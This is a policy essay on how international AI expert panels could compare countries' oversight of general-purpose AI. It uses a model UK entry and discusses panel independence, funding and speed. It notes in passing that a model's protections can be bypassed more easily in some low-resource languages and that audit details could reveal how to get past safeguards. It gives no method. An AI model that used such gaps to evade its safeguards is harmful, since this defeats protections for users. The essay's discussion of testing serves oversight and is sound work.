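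Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a useful review might reveal how to get past a model's safeguards or which attacks a government cannot detect. ICAO has partly solved this problem in aviation. Anyone can look up its safety audit scores, but it restricts access to some results from a second audit programme, which covers security against terrorism and sabotage. It told its Assembly that this programme had 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 states at the end of 2024, but posted the details on a restricted portal. A GPAI scheme could likewise publish how many models a regulator had examined and how many faults it had followed up, and share details of the faults only with governments able to act on them.

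## What international expert assessments cover and would need to cover

Two groups of scientists now report regularly to governments on general-purpose AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both assess published evidence, so they do not need the permission that peer reviewers need to read a government's files. Both describe weaknesses in oversight, but neither compares national systems one by one.

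### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared body of evidence on advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026.

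A team of more than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report and had full discretion over its content. Governments and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The nominees are often scientists. Australia's, for example, was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The 32 countries and organisations listed in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

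Outside specialists, civil society groups and companies also reviewed drafts. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If experts still disagree, the procedures allow the writers to record dissenting views.

Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. This does little harm while the subject is the risks of AI. But if the writers began to compare evaluation institutes, the UK institute's staff would be supporting the team that judged their employer.

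The 2026 edition is narrower in scope than the first, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The team has also tried to publish more often. In the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), released in October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

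On oversight, Bengio and colleagues mostly describe methods, such as audits, red-teaming and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use). They report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most efforts to manage risk are still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes the further difficulty that developers often keep key information to themselves.

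The most useful finding for comparing countries in international expert assessments is that no established mechanism exists to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. This finding is about the world as a whole. A comparison would also have to record, for each country, whether any authority can question that decision and whether one ever has.

### The UN panel

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's panel, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them to serve in a personal capacity. China and the US have two members each, and the co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

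Under resolution 79/325, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The United Nations presents this report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the same resolution set up. The panel (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. According to the report's web page, the next report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

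The panel publishes thematic briefs between annual reports. The first, in September 2026, covered the breach of Hugging Face, and the second, in November, covered how countries build AI capacity.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI decides for itself what goes into its reports. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. In the press release for the panel's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN said that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

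The two assessments share contributors, and one cites the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. Besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf worked on the 2026 Safety Report, both as senior advisers. The panel also cites that report for two of its main claims about governance. The first is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave it too late to act. The second is that current governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient.

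### What the panel found about national oversight

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, ranging from binding laws to codes of ethics. It found that they rarely include a way to measure their real-world effects. Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective governance instruments are, and warns that governance without measurement risks becoming symbolic.

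The panel also argues that evaluators should evaluate the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, environment and users. This is sound advice for assessing harm, since the same model can be much more dangerous with access to a bank account than in a chat window. But it makes countries harder to compare. The EU's strictest duties apply to models and China's filing rules apply to services, so test results from the two would cover different things even if both authorities published everything.

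The panel objects that standard frameworks for measuring capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions, but miss whether people have the skills to govern AI and whether their circumstances allow them to use those skills. The second brief, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, also argues that figures for computing power, models and training show only part of a country's capacity, which also depends on expertise, relevant data and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

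OECD figures show how counting institutions can hide differences in what countries require. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of OECD members have bodies responsible for AI governance in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment. An index that awarded a point for having such a body would give most of these countries the same score, whether or not they require the assessment.

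Neither assessment uses such findings to compare countries, and both arrange their chapters by subject. However, the panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, which would be the obvious place to start such a comparison.

### What a sound comparison would contain

Every entry needs to state whether its finding concerns a model or a product built on it, and the date on which the finding held. The date matters because restrictions can come and go within weeks. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the US export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, but that the government reversed it after 18 days. Assessors who chose 20 June would have recorded one of the strongest restraints that any government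 had placed on a frontier developer, but it would no longer have been in force a month later.

For each duty, the entry should state who must act, what they must do, the deadline and the penalty. Schwab and colleagues offer a compact layout that shows the instrument with the most legal force for each jurisdiction and area of governance, and marks whether it covers AI in general or only through one sector, such as banking. The entry should also record where they confirmed that no instrument exists.

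The entry should then specify what a model must achieve to pass. A column that records only whether testing is required would hide the difference between China's exact pass rates and a provision with no threshold. If the developer sets its own threshold, as in the EU code, the entry should record that.

An authority needs powers, staff and access to examine a model, so the three should be assessed together. Existing frameworks mainly grade formal arrangements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, gives its lowest grade for oversight bodies to countries that have not identified or proposed one. Countries that have designated or proposed a body score higher if its mandate is unclear or limited, and higher still if the mandate is well defined. The scale is clear and easy to apply, but a country could move up it before hiring anyone. Assessors should also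 count filled posts and record what access the authority obtained, for how long and to which version of the model.

Independence is separate from capacity, because an institute can have excellent staff whose findings a minister can suppress. Useful facts include who appoints and dismisses the head, who pays for the work, who can block publication, and which companies senior staff came from. These facts are easier to find than evidence that an interest changed a result, so the entry should record the two separately.

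Records of use are the numbers of models examined, requests sent, faults followed up and releases delayed. Like counts of fines, these numbers need denominators, because an institute that tested eight models may have covered nearly all of that year's important releases or only a small fraction.

An entry should show whether the country's testers get the same results as other testers do on the same model. The joint tests of 2024 showed that nobody can assume this. For most countries the accurate entry will be "never tested", which is still useful to a government considering relying on that country's results.

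Assessors should be free to write that they cannot attribute a change in outcomes to one country's rules. If the form requires a number, they will supply one anyway, probably the count of reported incidents.

Companies in Japan seem to follow guidance that has no legal force. To find out where this happens, assessors would have to interview more than one person in each country, including both company staff and officials.

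Some of the questions should be different for countries without frontier developers. In its second brief, the panel says these countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. Whichever they choose, few will ever order an American laboratory to change a model, so it is fairer to ask whether their authorities can get foreign test results, learn of incidents that affect their citizens, and test products in local languages. Testing in local languages is partly a safety matter. The UN Innovation Network notes that users can bypass a model's protections more easily in some languages with few digital resources, and test sets written with native speakers would show which languages these are.

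Finally, each finding should carry a stated level of confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a workable method, in which authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates AI governance arrangements on a four-point scale, usefully lists the primary sources behind each rating in an appendix, so a critic can dispute a particular claim about a particular institution. The study leaves out China because its author could not read the regulations in Chinese. A panel with members from every region should not have this problem.

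### A model entry

The United Kingdom is a good example because its institute publishes more than most. The entry below uses 30 July 2026, the date Schwab and colleagues closed their legal search.

| Item | United Kingdom, 30 July 2026 | Confidence, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object | General-purpose models and products built on them; military uses excluded | Not applicable |
| Duties on developers | No binding duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Twelve binding provisions, all from laws on online safety and crime, apply to others | High: systematic search, with review by an outside expert |
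| Thresholds | No compulsory pass mark identified; coverage uncertain | Low: technical test documents need a separate search |
| Powers | The AI Security Institute cannot compel access or order a remedy | High: it has no statutory basis |
| Staff and money | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Medium: the institute's own figures |
| Access | Some unreleased models, by agreement, including Anthropic's Mythos. Share of major releases not established | Medium: known cases may not be typical |
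| Independence | Part of a government department; several leaders came from AI companies | High for these facts, low for any effect on findings |
| Record of use | More than 30 models tested by December 2025; no forced delay of a release known | Medium: no list of tests to check against |
| Test agreement | In 2024, 1.6 points from the US institute on mathematics after the teams compared methods, and 9.4 points on reading with different prompts | High for those two tests, low for dangerous capabilities |
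| Outcomes | Developers repaired some faults that the institute found; no estimate of harm prevented | Medium for repairs, low for harm |
| Informal force | Developers give access without a legal duty | High for the fact, low for the reason |
| Frontier developers | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company | High |

The entry has no total score. Readers will think poorly of the British system if they care most about legal certainty and well of it if they care most about technical skill. Either way, they can find the relevant row and see how far to trust it.

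It also shows which gaps are easy to fill. The gap on harm is harder for anyone to fill, but the institute could use its own records to supply the share of major releases it tested and the type of access it had each time, unless its agreements with developers forbid it. If they do, the entry should record that too.

The confidence levels here are one reader's judgement. In a real assessment, two people would assign them independently, and someone other than British officials would write the entry.

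### Informing without prescribing

Both assessments are meant to inform governments. The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and endorses no regulatory approach, and the UN panel must not be prescriptive. These limits raise the question of whether bodies with such mandates can judge governments at all.

The IPCC has worked under a similar rule for decades. Its 2022 report on cutting emissions has a chapter on national and sub-national policies and institutions. The chapter counts climate laws, describes the kinds of institution that countries have built, and judges types of policy, such as carbon taxes, by criteria that include cost, fairness and effect on emissions. The report uses individual countries as cases but doesn't score or rank them.

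An AI panel could draw the line in the same place. It could report that the British institute cannot compel a developer to give it access, and assess from evidence whether authorities that can compel disclosure learn things that voluntary testers do not, without telling Parliament to legislate. Ranking Britain fourth would go beyond description, because the rank depends on weights that the panel has no scientific basis for choosing.

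Governments may still take a factual entry as criticism, and newspapers could quickly turn the table into a ranking. Aviation and financial assessors can cite standards that the members accepted in advance. The panel has no such standards for AI oversight, which is another reason for it to report facts by item without giving scores.

Governments should be able to correct errors of fact before publication, but how much further their role should go is harder to settle. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares governments' roles in different expert panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help define the questions that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity examine. They also review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts remain responsible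 for the evidence. This gives governments a reason to accept the results, but also a chance to remove what they dislike. In 2014, government delegates took figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of an IPCC summary, although the figures stayed in the full report.

The UN panel has no such approval stage, so a government that disliked its entry could not remove it, but could more easily ignore it. A reasonable compromise would be to print each government's comments and the panel's reply beside its entry, without giving anyone a veto.

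### The dispute over independence

Countries disagreed from the start about how independent the panel should be from governments. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the US. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and passed a vague resolution. In the older panels, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest.

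Tucker and colleagues, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the preliminary report leaves open whether the panel is independent. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it doesn't disclose the amounts, any conditions or its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Some other bodies disclose more. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

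They also asked in July whether states could filter what the panel publishes. The September press release largely answers this by stating that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. It does not answer the questions about funding and members' interests. Tucker and colleagues want pooled funding, a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must step aside, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The secretariat sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate on digital technology. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted the secretariat there.

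These proposals would matter more for a comparison of countries than for a report on AI in general. Germany and Japan both help to pay for the panel, and their systems would be among the first to assess. At a minimum, nobody should assess the country that appointed, employs or funds them.

Another complaint is that the panel plays down disagreement, although its mandate is to document it as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each. A confidence column partly addresses this, but where members disagree about a finding, the entry should give both readings.

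They also object that the panel dwells on how inadequate largely untested governance frameworks are when it could build on instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules. This criticism is stronger for China than for the EU. When the panel published, Chinese regulators had been applying their rules on generative AI for almost three years, while the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models would not begin for another month.

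*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the definition of AI used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that they infer from inputs how to generate outputs. The paper argues that this wording obscures the role of designers and developers, and that policies based on it will do the same. By contrast, the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act describes a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy.

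Elsewhere, in a passage on page 38 that Salvaggio himself calls sensible, the panel does find that human decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. The definition alone is therefore unlikely to mislead a careful reader, but people copy definitions into laws more often than they copy passages like this one. A comparison of national systems can easily avoid the problem, because each duty must already be matched to the person or company that has to carry it out.

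### Military uses, company evidence and the calendar

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to non-military matters. The panel takes this to exclude even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. Civil and military work overlap in this field, as the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory shows, and some governments may keep their best testers in secret programmes. An entry should therefore mark such work as "outside the mandate", to distinguish it from a confirmed absence or an uncertain search. The exclusion also means a government could take an unflattering testing programme out of view by moving it to the defence ministry.

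Dependence on developers is harder to avoid. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns about companies assessing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. One of their examples is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit. But METR needs developers' cooperation for some of its work, as its investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed. A comparison of countries would have the same problem wherever a national authority had accepted a company's figures without checking them. Assessors could note in the entry whether each fact came from the developer, the government, or someone who checked it independently.

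The clearest advantage of international AI assessments over those of the IPCC is speed. IPCC cycles take six to seven years, and those of the biodiversity panel take about three. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months, it would grow three- to eightfold in a year. Over six and a half years, even the slower rate would multiply it more than 2,000 times. Such a trend can't be expected to hold that long, but a six-year cycle would still be too slow to describe what authorities have to oversee.

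Even a yearly report can miss a great deal. The 2026 Safety Report and the UN's preliminary report both came out before the EU's enforcement powers began in August, so neither could assess how those powers were used. Faster publication leaves less time for checking. Oweke notes that the long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

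A comparison can update its parts at different rates. Small teams could check laws, powers and staffing every year and issue a dated correction when something important changes. Studies of outcomes need several years of data and a slower, fuller review.

### What could be ready by May 2027

The model entry contains eleven findings below its first row, so a dozen jurisdictions would need 132. The legal mapping by Schwab and colleagues has 587 records, but many of the 132 findings would take longer than coding a legal clause, because assessors would have to write to authorities and interview people. A panel with a secretariat and outside researchers could still manage this number if it starts with jurisdictions that have a frontier developer or an evaluation institute.

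The panel could fill in the legal rows first. Schwab and colleagues have covered much of the legal material, but not for the US or China, so the panel would need new work on the two most important countries. Powers and published budgets are also easy to collect. Data on test agreement are available only for the few institutes that have run shared tests, and the outcomes row would be mostly empty.

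Before committing to a larger comparison, the panel could use its planned brief on governance instruments to test the method on three or four sharply different jurisdictions, perhaps the EU, the UK, China and Kenya. Two teams could fill in the same entries separately and publish where they disagreed.

Some governments will not reply to the panel's questions, just as some did not reply to the OECD's survey on digital government. The panel cannot make them answer, but it can publish the question, the date it asked and the words "no reply".
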